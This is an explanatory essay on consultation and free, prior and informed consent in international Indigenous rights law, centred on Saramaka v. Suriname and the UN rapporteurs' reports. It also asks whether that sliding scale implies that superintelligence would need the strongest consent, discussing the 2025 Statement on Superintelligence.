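# Scaling consent to the size of a project, and whether superintelligence would need the strongest consent

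## Consultation, consent and the question about superintelligence

Under international law on Indigenous and tribal peoples, a government that plans a project on a people's land must consult them first, and for some projects it also needs their consent. Suppose a government wants to widen a dirt road across a people's hunting ground. It must talk to them before it settles the route and make an honest attempt to reach agreement, but if the talks fail it may still build the road. Now suppose it wants to dam the river, and the reservoir will flood the villages and force everyone to move. Under the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a government may not relocate a people without their agreement, so they can stop the dam by refusing.

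The rule behind these two cases is a sliding scale, in which a project needs stronger agreement the more it affects the people who have to live with it. The leading statement of this rule is *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights required consent for large projects with a major impact on a people's territory. Some people now use similar language about artificial intelligence, arguing that if a dam needs the consent of the people in the valley, a technology that could alter the whole world should need the consent of everyone in it. Whether that follows depends on what the law means by consent, who holds the right to it and why.

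### Being asked and being able to refuse

*Consultation* is a good-faith discussion with the affected people that starts early and aims at agreement, but the state may still decide alone afterward. *Consent* means that the affected people may accept or refuse a project, and that it may not proceed without their agreement.

Consultation is easily confused with consent because, in this body of law, consent is its aim. Under Article 19 of the UN Declaration, states are to consult Indigenous peoples "in order to obtain" their consent. James Anaya, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on Indigenous rights, argued in *Analysis of the duty of States to consult with indigenous peoples* (2009) that the article makes consent the objective of the talks but does not give Indigenous peoples a general veto over whatever may affect them. How much weight the objective carries depends on the interests at stake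 and the likely impact. So a state that tries honestly for agreement and fails has done its duty and can build the road, but it can't build the dam without consent.

Even the weaker duty, to consult, requires more than a public meeting. Anaya wanted something close to negotiation, held while the people can still change the outcome, rather than a procedure in which officials merely inform them of a decision already made or in the making. He had seen many consultations fail because the people concerned had no part in designing them, so he wanted both sides to agree on the procedure itself. In return, he asked the peoples to seek consensus too, and to avoid inflexible positions where a measure rests on a legitimate public interest. That request is reasonable for consultation but harder to reconcile with consent, since a right to refuse means little if its holder must always be flexible about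 using it.

The stronger requirement is usually called *free, prior and informed consent*, or FPIC. Under it, consent counts only if a people gives it without pressure, before the decision, and with knowledge of the likely effects.

Consent is *free* if nobody has pressured the people into giving it. Threats are the most obvious form of pressure, but Anaya also worried about unequal bargaining power. Indigenous peoples typically have less money, political influence and technical knowledge than the ministry or company they are negotiating with, so the state should help pay for what they need in order to negotiate. Paying for their advisers gives the government a way to pressure them, which Anaya insisted it must not use.

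Consultation is *prior* if it comes before the decision, which is earlier than many governments would like. A ministry that wants to let a company mine or build a dam should consult the villagers before it grants the concession. If it signs the concession and then sends the company's staff to talk to them, it has started too late. It has also left the consultation to a party whose main interest is profit, and on Anaya's account the state remains responsible whatever the company does.

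Consent is *informed* if the people have full and objective information about every aspect of the project that will affect them. The state has to ensure that the project's environmental and social impacts are studied, and present the results early enough for the people to understand them and respond.

States must also deal with a people through its own representative institutions, a condition that the three adjectives leave out. A signature from a headman whom the ministry picked is therefore not the people's consent.

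### Which of the rules bind states

The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, adopted the Indigenous and Tribal Peoples Convention, also called Convention 169, in 1989. The treaty binds only the states that have ratified it, about two dozen. They must consult indigenous and tribal peoples in good faith "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent", which for most measures leaves the final decision with the state.

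The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. It is not a treaty and does not itself bind states, although UN bodies and some courts rely on it heavily. The declaration requires consent before a people is relocated from its land or hazardous waste is stored or disposed of there. In other situations, it treats consent as a general aim. Only four states voted against it, and one of them, Australia, endorsed it in 2009.

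The American Convention on Human Rights, a 1969 treaty, binds the states in the Americas that have joined it. It does not mention Indigenous peoples. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the Convention, has derived the duty to consult from rights that belong to everybody, especially the right to property. The Court's judgments bind the state in the case, but compliance can be slow. The Court ruled in 2001 that Nicaragua had to give the community of Awas Tingni title to its ancestral land, and the government did so in December 2008.

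The expert committees that monitor two UN treaties with a far wider membership, on racial discrimination and on civil and political rights, have also interpreted those treaties as including the duty. In 1997 the committee on racial discrimination told states to take no decision directly relating to Indigenous peoples' rights and interests without their informed consent. Taken literally, this would require consent whatever the size of the project, even for the dirt road. But it is part of a general recommendation, which guides states in applying the treaty and does not have the treaty's legal force.

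Special Rapporteurs are independent experts whom the UN's Human Rights Council appoints to report on a subject. The one for Indigenous peoples takes up complaints, writes to governments, visits countries whose governments agree to it, and publishes findings and recommendations. No state has to follow them. The rapporteurs matter because they have done much of the work of explaining how these scattered provisions fit together.

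The duty to consult has a firmer legal basis than the requirement of consent for large projects. Several binding treaties establish the duty to consult, while the consent requirement rests mainly on the rulings of a regional court and on persuasive but non-binding documents. Anyone who hopes to extend the rule beyond Indigenous peoples would be relying on the consent requirement.

### Who holds the right

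Convention 169 covers indigenous and tribal peoples. Indigenous peoples descend from those who lived in a country or region before conquest, colonisation or the drawing of its present borders, and they have kept at least some of their own institutions. Tribal peoples need not descend from earlier inhabitants, but their social, cultural and economic conditions set them apart from the rest of the nation, and they live at least partly by their own customs or under special laws. The Saramaka, whose ancestors escaped from slavery in Suriname, are a tribal people in this sense. The Convention also treats whether a group identifies itself as indigenous or tribal as a fundamental criterion. The UN Declaration does not define indigenous peoples.

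The right to consultation or consent belongs to the people as a group. If each household held the right separately, a company could buy out the households one at a time, or a single family could block a clinic that all the others wanted. Much of what the law protects here, such as land that a community holds in common, a language or a way of life, is also something no one person could maintain alone.

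The duty to consult rests legally on *self-determination*, the right of a people to decide its own political status and development, which Article 3 of the Declaration affirms for Indigenous peoples. Anaya derived the duty from this right and from wider principles of democracy and government by consent. He also argued that the duty exists to reverse a long historical pattern in which governments made the important decisions for these peoples and imposed them, in ways that threatened their survival.

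Anaya thought a state should make most decisions through ordinary democratic processes, often with a chance for the public to comment. But Indigenous peoples tend to be politically marginal, and their particular concerns go unheard in those processes. The special duty therefore applies when a decision may have what Anaya called a *differentiated effect*, meaning that it may affect Indigenous peoples in ways that the rest of society does not feel. A rise in the national sales tax would not normally have such an effect, but a land law that applies to the entire country might, because it can conflict with the way a people has traditionally held its land.

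### Superintelligence and the 2025 Statement

*Superintelligence* means an AI system that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The wording follows the preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. According to the preamble, many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building such a system in the coming decade.

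The Statement is a single sentence. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the plan must have "strong public buy-in".

Definitions of superintelligence differ. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's launch release in the version now on its website, requires only that the system outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* adds that the system improves itself. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that no human can control. If superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, no scientific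 consensus that it can be controlled could ever form, and a prohibition conditional on that consensus would be permanent. Defining superintelligence by performance leaves open whether people could control it, so that definition is better for a discussion of consent.

The signatories are unusually mixed. They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* attributes the presence of conservatives such as Bannon to the organisers' attempt to reach Trump's movement.

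Most of the signatures came quickly. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 on the day of the launch and almost 65,000 by the end of the month, according to its *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. On 26 July 2026 the Statement's own site showed 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition on the campaign group Ekō's site. But on 17 June 2026 the institute's list of open letters had shown 134,015 beside the Statement, nearly twice as many, so the two totals can hardly count the same thing. The lower figure seems safer because it is more recent and comes from the Statement's own site. Neither total measures public agreement, since both count only people who came forward to sign.

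The 2025 Statement added a call for prohibition and a role for the public, neither of which was in the Center for AI Safety's 2023 open letter, the *Statement on AI Risk*. The earlier letter urged the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Legislators have since taken up the prohibition. Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI campaigns for a ban, reported that on 8 September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced legislation in the United States.

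### The question

The people behind the Statement describe it in different terms. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, complained in the launch release about a lack of consultation: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, called the Statement a proposal to require adequate safety measures and denied that it was a ban in the usual sense. His description fits the condition about scientific consensus but omits the one about the public, though most people might not want even a perfectly safe system. The text is closer to consent than either man's description suggests, because a prohibition that stays in place until the public supports lifting it lets the public refuse, at least on paper. The Statement does not define "strong public buy-in".

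The law on Indigenous peoples is relevant here. If larger projects need stronger agreement, does the largest conceivable project need the strongest?

The claim that superintelligence would need the strongest consent is an argument by analogy, not a statement of existing law. The instruments described above protect Indigenous and tribal peoples, and none of them gives humanity at large a right to consent to a technology. No known court ruling or rapporteur's report extends the rule to superintelligence, and the Statement does not mention Indigenous rights. Anyone convinced by the analogy has a moral or political reason to want such a rule, but would still have to persuade governments to adopt one.

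The word "strongest" is also ambiguous. The sliding scale stops rising at a threshold, above which consultation is not enough and the people may refuse. A dam that drowns ten valleys therefore needs the same consent from a people as a dam that drowns one. Saying that superintelligence needs the strongest consent may mean only that it belongs above this threshold. It could also mean a stricter requirement than any that now protects an Indigenous people, such as the agreement of almost everyone alive.

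## What the Inter-American Court decided in Saramaka v. Suriname

The case that produced the sliding scale began as a dispute about logging. From 1997 the government of Suriname, on the north coast of South America, granted timber and mining concessions in forest where the Saramaka people had lived for centuries, without consulting them as a people. In October 2000 an association of Saramaka leaders and twelve Saramaka captains complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which examines complaints against states. In August 2002, according to the case history *Saramaka People v. Suriname*, the Commission asked Suriname to suspend all the concessions. It referred the case to the Court in 2006, and the Court gave judgment on 28 November 2007.

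### The Saramaka and their territory

The Saramaka are one of Suriname's Maroon peoples, whose founders escaped from slavery into the interior. In *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights put their number at between 25,000 and 34,000, spread over 63 communities on the Upper Suriname River and some displaced villages to the north and west. They farm, hunt and fish there, and take timber for houses and boats. Their sacred sites lie throughout the forest.

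The Saramaka belong to twelve clans. Each clan controls its own land, but the territory ultimately belongs to the whole people. A clan cannot sell its land to outsiders. One head captain testified that if a clan tried, the others could stop the sale because it would affect the life of all Saramaka.

The Court did not rule on the best-known project in this territory, the Afobaka hydroelectric dam. Construction began in 1961, and the reservoir flooded part of the Saramaka's land. *The greenest country in the world* (Ramirez Gomez and Bourgoin, 2024), an advocacy report written at the request of Saramaka leaders, reports that the reservoir displaced more than 9,000 people. The Court neither confirmed nor rejected any figure. The Saramaka's lawyers had argued that the dam was still doing harm, by cutting people off from flooded land and crowding the displaced into villages whose forest could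 barely feed them. The Court declined to consider the dam because the Commission's application sets the facts of a case, and the Commission had mentioned the dam in only one sentence, as history. The Court therefore did not need to answer Suriname's further objection that the Netherlands still governed the country in the 1960s.

### Why the land counted as property

The Court has based the duty to consult on the right to property in Article 21 of the American Convention. The article does not mention communal ownership, but in earlier cases from Nicaragua and Paraguay the Court had held that it covers land an Indigenous community owns in common. Such a community depends on its land for its culture, spiritual life and food, and may cease to exist as a community without that land.

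The Saramaka's claim was harder for two reasons. They are not indigenous to Suriname, and Suriname had not ratified Convention 169, which the Court had used to interpret Article 21 in the Paraguayan cases. On the first difficulty, the Court reasoned that the Saramaka, as a tribal people, have the same kind of special relationship with their ancestral territory as Indigenous peoples have with theirs, so they need the same protection.

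To work around the missing ratification, the Court relied on a clause that forbids reading the American Convention more narrowly than another treaty the state has joined. Suriname had joined the two main UN human rights covenants. Their shared first article gives all peoples a right of self-determination and forbids depriving a people of its means of subsistence. A UN committee had already applied that article to Indigenous peoples. The Court used it to interpret Article 21 of the Convention, the right to property, and concluded that the Saramaka may own their territory in common, according to their own tradition. Self-determination therefore supports the judgment only indirectly, because the Court did not enforce it as a separate right.

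Suriname replied that its law already respected the Saramaka's "interests", but admitted that they had only a privilege to use land belonging to the state. Because a government can take back a privilege, the Court required legal title. Suriname also said that it could not tell who among the Saramaka owned what, and the Court told it to resolve this by asking them. Finally, Suriname argued that a special law for the Saramaka might discriminate against everybody else. The Court answered that treating people differently when their situations differ is not necessarily discriminatory.

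The Court still had to decide who had rights to the natural resources on and under the land. Head Captain Wazen Eduards testified that his people own everything from the treetops to the deepest place underground, while Suriname claimed all natural resources for the state. The Court took a middle position, holding that Article 21 protects the resources that a people has traditionally used and needs for "the very survival, development and continuation" of its way of life. Timber met this test because the Saramaka build with it and have long sold it, but gold did not because they have never relied on it.

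This distinction matters less in practice, because nearly any extraction in a rainforest will damage something that the people living there need. A gold mine, for example, pollutes the creeks that the Saramaka drink from and fish in, so the Court held that the state has to consult them about gold as well.

### The survival limit and the three safeguards

The Court rejected a strict reading of Article 21, which would let the Saramaka block every mine and logging camp if nearly every one damages a protected resource. Article 21 allows the law to subordinate the use of property to the interest of society. Under conditions the Court had already set, the law must provide for the restriction in advance, and the restriction must be necessary, proportionate and aimed at a legitimate objective in a democratic society. Any landowner could invoke these conditions.

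For Indigenous and tribal peoples, the Court added one more condition, the *survival limit*. The state may not restrict a people's property so far that the restriction denies their survival as a people. In support, the Court cited a 1994 decision of the UN Human Rights Committee, *Länsman v. Finland*, which allowed development that limits a minority's culture as long as the development does not extinguish their way of life.

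The survival limit applies in addition to the other conditions, and the Court did not present it as an interest to be weighed against others. Suppose a new dam would supply cheap electricity to all of Suriname but end the Saramaka's existence as a people. Under a proportionality test alone, the government could argue that the benefit to hundreds of thousands of people outweighs the loss to some thirty thousand, but the survival limit rules out that argument.

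A limit of this kind is hard to police after the event, because a court cannot restore a river valley. The Court therefore required three safeguards before the state grants any concession on Saramaka land:

- The Saramaka must participate effectively in the decision, in line with their own customs and traditions.
- They must receive a reasonable benefit from the project.
- Independent and technically capable experts, working under the state's supervision, must first assess its environmental and social impact.

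The benefit-sharing safeguard follows from the ordinary rule that a state must compensate those whose property it takes. The Court extended that rule to cover the loss of normal use. A people that keeps title to its land but can no longer hunt in half its forest because of a project is therefore entitled to a reasonable share of what the project earns.

### From consultation to consent

The consent requirement is part of the first safeguard, participation. For every project, the Court required consultation much like the kind Anaya later described, including a warning about any environmental or health risks.

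The Court held that when a large-scale project would have a major impact within Saramaka territory, the state must also obtain the Saramaka people's free, prior and informed consent.

The sources the Court cited for this step were not strong. It quoted Rodolfo Stavenhagen, then the UN Special Rapporteur, who had called consent essential in major development projects. It also referred to "other international bodies and organizations", but its footnote cites only the UN committee on racial discrimination, in comments on Ecuador, and neither source was binding. The Court had quoted Article 32 of the UN Declaration a little earlier. Under that article, states should consult in order to obtain consent before they approve any project affecting a people's land, and there is no separate rule for large projects.

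Suriname had accepted that the level of consultation is "obviously a function of the nature and content of the rights" of the tribe, and the Court gave this point the most weight. The Court agreed with Suriname and, in the same sentence, also required consent for major plans.

Suriname had conceded much less than that. It had stated that the level of consultation depends on the nature of the people's rights, but had not mentioned consent or the size of the project. Since Suriname believed that the Saramaka had only a privilege to use state land, its version of the scale might have given them very little. By this point the Court had replaced the privilege with a right to property, which changed the result of applying Suriname's own principle. The judges themselves then made the outcome depend on the project's impact as well, and required consent at the upper end of the scale.

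The judges had the authority to require the people's consent to projects with a major impact, since interpreting the Convention is their job. But they explained the requirement only briefly, and did not say why a major impact should call for consent when a state could also respond with stricter expert review or higher compensation. The best explanation in the judgment is that the safeguards are meant to preserve the people's relationship with their land, on which their survival depends. A large project is more likely to destroy that relationship, and a right to refuse lets the people stop the project before that happens.

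### Three wordings of the threshold

The Court described the threshold for consent three times in four paragraphs, in different words each time. In paragraph 134, it required consent for large-scale projects that would have "a major impact within Saramaka territory". In paragraph 136, it reported the view of other bodies, which referred to projects with "a significant impact on the right of use and enjoyment" of ancestral territories. In paragraph 137, it required consent for major plans that may have "a profound impact on the property rights" of the Saramaka "to a large part of their territory".

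Suppose a company wants to dig a huge open-pit gold mine that would take up one per cent of the territory and ruin the drinking water of three villages. The mine would have a major impact within Saramaka territory, so the company would need consent under paragraph 134. It would also significantly affect the villagers' use of their land. But the rest of the territory might be unharmed, and under paragraph 137 the government could argue that the mine doesn't affect "a large part" of the territory, so consultation is enough.

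Paragraph 137 is more protective than paragraph 134 in one respect. It covers plans that *may* have a profound impact, while paragraph 134 covers projects that *would* have a major one. The difference matters when a project's effects are uncertain. A tailings dam with a one in twenty chance of bursting and poisoning the whole river may have a profound impact, but few people would say that it would have one.

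Paragraph 137 is the most likely to state the rule, because the Court draws its conclusion there. Paragraph 136 is the least likely, because it only reports what others have said. Still, the judges gave no sign that they meant the wordings to differ, and a careful drafter who wanted three tests would have explained how they fit together. The order to Suriname does not resolve the matter, because it requires the country to recognise the Saramaka's right to give or withhold consent "when necessary".

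### What the Court found about the concessions

Suriname granted at least four logging concessions and a number of mining concessions between 1997 and 2004 without meeting even the duties that apply to every project. The Court therefore did not have to apply the consent rule to any of them.

A district commissioner, Rudy Strijk, told the judges that the government consulted the Saramaka only if an area contained sacred sites, cemeteries or farm plots. No one had reported any traditional Saramaka sites in the logging areas, so he had thought consultation "not necessary". But a map made with the Saramaka showed that they hunted, fished and gathered forest products throughout those areas. The state had not carried out an impact assessment that might have revealed this.

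The companies built poor bridges that blocked creeks, and the standing water turned farmland into swamp. Robert Goodland, a former chief environmental adviser to the World Bank Group who testified for the Saramaka, called the companies' work "among the worst planned, most damaging and wasteful logging possible". The companies took a considerable quantity of valuable timber, and the Saramaka received nothing for it.

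On this evidence the Court found that Suriname had violated the Saramaka's right to property. It reached the same conclusion about the small-scale gold concessions, and noted that no large-scale mining had yet taken place in the territory. It also found violations of the rights to recognition as a legal person and to judicial protection. Suriname's law did not recognise the Saramaka as a group that could own land or bring a case, so they had no effective way to defend their territory in the country's courts.

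Suriname would have lost on these findings even without the consent rule, and lawyers usually give less weight to statements that a court did not need for its decision. But the Court also ordered Suriname to put the right to consent into its law, so the rule is part of what the country must carry out.

The judges imposed a second consent requirement, which applied regardless of a project's size. They gave Suriname three years to mark out the Saramaka's territory and grant them collective title to it. Until Suriname did this, it could not allow anything that might affect the existence, value, use or enjoyment of the land without the Saramaka's consent, so even a modest logging concession needed their agreement.

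### The 2008 interpretation

In March 2008 Suriname asked the Court to explain the judgment. According to the Court's summary of the request, the government wanted to know what level of impact was acceptable and warned that an unbalanced reading could obstruct the country's development. In a reply published by the Forest Peoples Programme (2010), which represented the Saramaka, their lawyers saw no ambiguity in four of Suriname's points but considered a ruling on the others imperative.

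The parties disagreed about the meaning of "survival". According to the lawyers, whose account the Court recorded, Suriname took the word to mean that a project must not endanger the lives of the Saramaka. Under that reading, the survival limit would prevent very little. A government could clear the forest and move everyone into flats in the capital without breaching the limit, as long as nobody died.

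The Inter-American Court of Human Rights rejected this reading in *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname*, issued on 12 August 2008. The Court explained that survival "signifies much more than physical survival". It means that the Saramaka can preserve their special relationship with their territory and keep their traditional way of life, with their own social structure, economy, customs and beliefs.

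When Suriname asked what level of impact was acceptable, the Court gave no figure. It wrote that the level may differ from case to case. The guiding principle is that the impact must not deny the Saramaka's ability to survive as a tribal people. The Court was restating its survival limit, having made the meaning clearer.

The Court also said that an impact assessment should cover the cumulative effect of existing and proposed projects, because ten concessions that each look harmless may together leave the Saramaka without enough forest to hunt in. This prevents a government from dividing one big scheme into small ones so that it appears to stay within the survival limit. The Court did not say whether several small projects can together require consent.

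The 2008 judgment also words the threshold in another way. Summarising its earlier ruling, the Court wrote that the state needs consent when large-scale projects "could affect the integrity" of the Saramaka's lands and natural resources. This looks like a much lower bar than "profound impact". In 2007 the Court had used almost the same words in a footnote to define a development or investment plan of *any* size, so if they now describe the threshold, only the phrase "large-scale" separates projects that need consent from those that do not. The Court probably did not intend so big a change, since it was summarising and cited the 2007 paragraphs as its source. Still, lawyers for an affected people have every reason to quote the later version against a mining company, whose lawyers will prefer paragraph 137.

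### What the Court left open

The Court did not say in either judgment how many hectares, households or dollars make a project large, or what share of a territory counts as "a large part". There is a case for leaving these thresholds open, since one hectare of burial ground may matter more to a people than a thousand hectares of ordinary forest, and any fixed number would invite companies to design their projects to stay just below it. But without a fixed number, a government and a people can both read the judgment honestly and disagree about whether a particular mine needs consent.

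The Court did not say who settles that disagreement. It wanted independent experts to assess a project's impact, but an expert can report that a mine will pollute two creeks without deciding whether that is "major". At one point the Court remarked that the state, which must always consult, has to ask whether it must also obtain consent. This suggests that the government decides first and a court may review its decision later. That arrangement is awkward because the government usually wants the project and saves itself trouble by classifying it as small.

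The Court also did not explain in its judgments how consent relates to the survival limit. Many projects could have a major impact on a territory without ending a people's existence, and it is clear enough that the people may accept or refuse those. It is less clear whether they may accept a project that would end their way of life, perhaps in exchange for a great deal of money. One can argue that the state is not restricting anyone's property if the owners agree, or that the limit protects the people's descendants, who have not agreed to anything.

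The Court's judgments also cover only Indigenous and tribal peoples. In 2008 the Court said that its safeguards apply to the Saramaka in particular and to "indigenous and tribal peoples in general". The case does not give a fishing town or a city district the right to refuse a dam. The Court did extend its earlier rulings on Indigenous peoples to the Saramaka, a tribal people whose ancestors came from Africa, because they depend on an ancestral territory in the same way. It relied on that dependence at each later stage of its reasoning, so extending the rule to people without such a tie would require a different reason.

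### Suriname's compliance

Suriname has carried out the parts of the judgment that required publication or payment. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Caso del Pueblo Saramaka vs. Surinam* (2018), a compliance order, the government published the ruling in Dutch, paid for radio broadcasts in the Saramaka language and reimbursed legal costs. In 2009 it paid the full US$675,000 in compensation into a community development fund.

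Suriname has not granted title to the land, which the Court had ordered it to do by 19 December 2010. In November 2011 the Court warned that any new concession granted since the judgment without the Saramaka's consent and a prior impact assessment would directly contravene its ruling. The Saramaka's lawyers asked the Court to revoke such concessions at once. The Court refused, because the 2007 judgment had not ordered revocation and it was now only monitoring Suriname's compliance with that judgment. It asked Suriname for information instead. The government sent its last report in April 2015. The Court asked for another in December 2016 and sent two reminders, but the government did not provide one.

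In June 2024, Ramirez Gomez and Bourgoin found that the land still had no legal recognition. By their count, the government had granted concessions over more than 447,000 hectares of Saramaka territory, close to a third of its 1.4 million hectares, and logging and mining there had increased fourfold since the judgment. A new 42.7-kilometre road gave a timber company access to the forest. Their report argues the Saramaka's side, but it cites the government's own position on recognising the territory. In 2013, the Saramaka had presented an official map of their territory, drawn up by a research centre that the state had commissioned. The government replied that it would recognise the borders only once parliament had passed a law on collective land rights, which parliament has repeatedly put off. When Saramaka leaders protested against new logging concessions in April 2023, officials said they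 could not know whether the concessions lay inside the territory.

Under the Court's interim order, the government needs the Saramaka's consent for anything that might affect their land until the land is titled. Delay should therefore limit the government's freedom to grant concessions, but in practice officials have used it as an excuse to grant more.

Ramirez Gomez and Bourgoin also write that, because of the judgment, consent should apply to any development project on Indigenous and tribal land across the Americas. That overstates the general rule, which requires only consultation for small projects. Their claim is nearly right for the Saramaka, as long as the interim order applies.

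## What United Nations rapporteurs and experts advise

In *The impact of large scale or major development projects*, Stavenhagen (2003) called consent "essential" for such projects on Indigenous land, and the Inter-American Court drew on this to support its consent rule. He was the first Special Rapporteur on Indigenous peoples, a post the UN created in 2001, and two more experts held it between 2008 and 2020. All three thought that some projects need the consent of the people they affect, but they differed on which ones, and the size of a project mattered less in the later reports.

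### Stavenhagen on large projects

Stavenhagen defined a "major development project" by listing kinds of investment, including roads and other infrastructure, large-scale mining, new towns, ports, tourist resorts and military bases. He set no minimum cost or area. He also set no minimum effect on people, because he thought the effect on Indigenous peoples is sometimes beneficial and very often devastating, but "never negligible".

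The harms he recorded begin with the loss of land. Governments evict or resettle people, and the forests and rivers that fed them are depleted. Communities break up, health and nutrition suffer for years, and protesters sometimes face harassment or violence.

Much of his evidence came from dams. In the Sardar Sarovar project on India's Narmada River, officials did not consult the Adivasi, the tribal people of the valley, arguing that the dam served a "public purpose". Planners did expect it to irrigate 1.8 million hectares in the state of Gujarat. But only the Adivasi living in the area the reservoir would flood could claim compensation or new land. Families who would lose fields to a canal, a new wildlife sanctuary or housing for the dam's workers often did not count as affected. A right to consent would have helped these families only if officials had first counted them as affected.

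Philippine law already gave Indigenous communities a right to refuse, but this did not help them either. The San Roque dam dispersed about 120 households, and silt and flooding upstream threatened nearly 5,000. Communities in the municipality of Itogon petitioned the national commission on Indigenous peoples to suspend the project because they had not consented, but the commissioners declined to act. Some families about to lose their homes accepted compensation, and their acceptance was then treated as consent.

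Stavenhagen concluded that a people's right to development includes a "right to say no". He also called consent a "necessary precondition" for any development project that affects an Indigenous area, whatever its size. *Development projects and indigenous peoples' land*, a legal study (Barelli, 2015), credits him with introducing the distinction between large and small projects that the Court adopted. This slightly overstates his role, because his subject was large projects and the Court added the lower standard for small ones.

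He did pass on a reason for having a scale, which came from the World Commission on Dams, a body that studied large dams around the world. In 2000 it recommended that the groups facing the greatest risk from a project have a matching place in the negotiations, because they have the greatest stake in the decision. This is a good reason to give people more say when they stand to lose more, but it doesn't establish when they should have a right to refuse.

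### Anaya's presumption

In 2009, Anaya proposed his own scale, in which the need for consent grows with a project's impact. For small impacts, such as that of a dirt road, consent is only the aim of the talks. A significant, direct impact on a people's lives or territory creates a "strong presumption" that the government should not go ahead without their consent. In certain contexts, that presumption "may harden into a prohibition".

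A presumption is a default that good enough reasons can overturn. Suppose a mine would take a fifth of a people's hunting ground, and they refuse it. Under the strong presumption, the government should drop the mine unless it has an exceptionally good reason to carry on, whereas a prohibition would allow no exceptions. Anaya did not explain in 2009 which reasons could overturn the presumption or who would have to prove them, so governments had a good deal of discretion in this middle part of his scale.

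He was more definite about the prohibition. He tied it to the two situations in which the UN Declaration requires consent outright: relocation (Article 10) and hazardous waste on Indigenous land (Article 29). He then cited the Saramaka judgment, which set a rule for large projects, as "in the same vein".

Neither article's consent requirement depends on a project's size. A small dam that forces one community off its land needs that community's consent, and so does a small toxic waste dump. A vast copper mine that displaces nobody and sends its waste elsewhere falls outside both articles, though the Saramaka rule might apply. Anaya did not say why the Declaration requires consent in these two cases. A likely reason is that relocation and toxic waste can each end a people's use of their land for generations, and money cannot make up for that loss.

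### The dispute over the word "veto"

States had been arguing since the 1990s over whether Indigenous peoples should have a veto when Anaya denied that they have a general "veto power". Barelli traces the dispute through the drafts of the Declaration. The 1993 draft would have let Indigenous peoples require a state to obtain their consent before it approved any project affecting their land. Five independent experts had produced that draft with Indigenous representatives, while government delegates took little part. The governments expected to protect their interests at the next stage, in the UN Commission on Human Rights. Several of them objected there that Indigenous peoples could veto projects meant to benefit a whole country, and proposed that states only have to "take account of" consent or "use their best efforts" to get it.

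The final text, Article 32, is a compromise that requires states to consult "in order to obtain" consent. Barelli reasons that this cannot amount to a general veto, because the drafters removed the wording that would have created one, but that it must be more than a right to be heard, because they also dropped the weakest proposals. Both inferences are reasonable, but the drafting history does not show where the rule lies between the two. Barelli therefore turns to the Declaration's articles on land and self-determination and to the practice of courts and UN bodies. He concludes that states need consent when a project is likely to do serious harm to a people's culture and, ultimately, their lives.

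Anaya regretted that so much of the debate was about whether Indigenous peoples could veto development. He held that the rules on consultation and consent exist to stop either side from imposing its will on the other, so they do not give Indigenous peoples a right to impose their will on a state that is acting legitimately and faithfully in the public interest.

This fits the rest of his scale if it denies only a *general* veto. A people that may refuse relocation and toxic waste, but not a road, has a veto over the first two in the ordinary sense of the word, though not a general veto.

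The remark about the public interest is harder to reconcile with the scale. Suppose a government wants to move a village to make way for a reservoir that will save a city from drought. It is acting legitimately and in the public interest, yet on Anaya's own reading of Article 10 the villagers may refuse, and their refusal is final. One could answer that the villagers impose nothing on anyone by staying, whereas the government would be moving them by force. That answer has some merit, although people in the city who go without water may disagree. It is simpler to read the remark as applying only where consent is an aim rather than a requirement.

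Anaya's dislike of the word "veto" is understandable, because he wanted governments and peoples to negotiate, and governments tend to stop listening when they hear it. But Barelli is right that one cannot leave out the question of whether peoples may refuse, because the answer changes the negotiation. If villagers know that the dam will go ahead whatever they say, they can bargain only over compensation, while a right to refuse also lets them bargain over the dam itself.

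A veto also has precedent in national law. Stavenhagen had pointed to Australia's Northern Territory, where a 1976 act, as amended in 1987, in effect lets Aboriginal landowners veto mining for five years at a time.

### Anaya's shift from size to rights

Anaya (2012), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the rights of indigenous peoples*, complained that the heavy focus on consultation and consent was "blurring understanding" of the law. He argued that consultation and consent protect other rights, such as those to property, culture, religion and health, and are not ends in themselves or stand-alone rights. Impact assessments, compensation and measures to reduce the damage protect the same rights in other ways. The place to start is therefore with which rights a project threatens, and how badly.

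His new test therefore requires the state to obtain consent if the rights at stake are essential to a group's survival as a distinct people and the project would significantly affect their ability to exercise them. Suppose a company wants to open a small quarry on the hill where a people buries its dead. The project may need consent under this test despite its size, because the hill matters so much to them and the quarry would destroy it.

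Anaya attributed the test to the Inter-American Court but left out the Court's condition that the project be large. Still, his version arguably fits the Court's reasons better than the Court's own wording does, because the judges were trying to protect the Saramaka's survival as a people, which a small project in the wrong place can also threaten.

He then went further and presumed that the state needs consent for extraction anywhere on land a people holds by custom, because their rights over that land are generally necessary to their survival. In *Extractive industries and indigenous peoples*, Anaya (2013) turned this presumption into a general rule that nobody should extract minerals, oil or gas within a people's territory without their consent. He defined the territory to include land they hold without official title and places that matter to their religion or culture. Extraction outside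 the territory may still need consent, depending on the type of project and how it might affect their rights.

This rule drops the size threshold, but Anaya's argument for it still relies on size. He thought "industrial-scale" extraction was so invasive that it invariably affects people's rights when it happens on their land. He could drop the threshold because he expected every such project to pass it. The rule covers only extractive industries, so it does not replace his 2009 scale for roads and dams.

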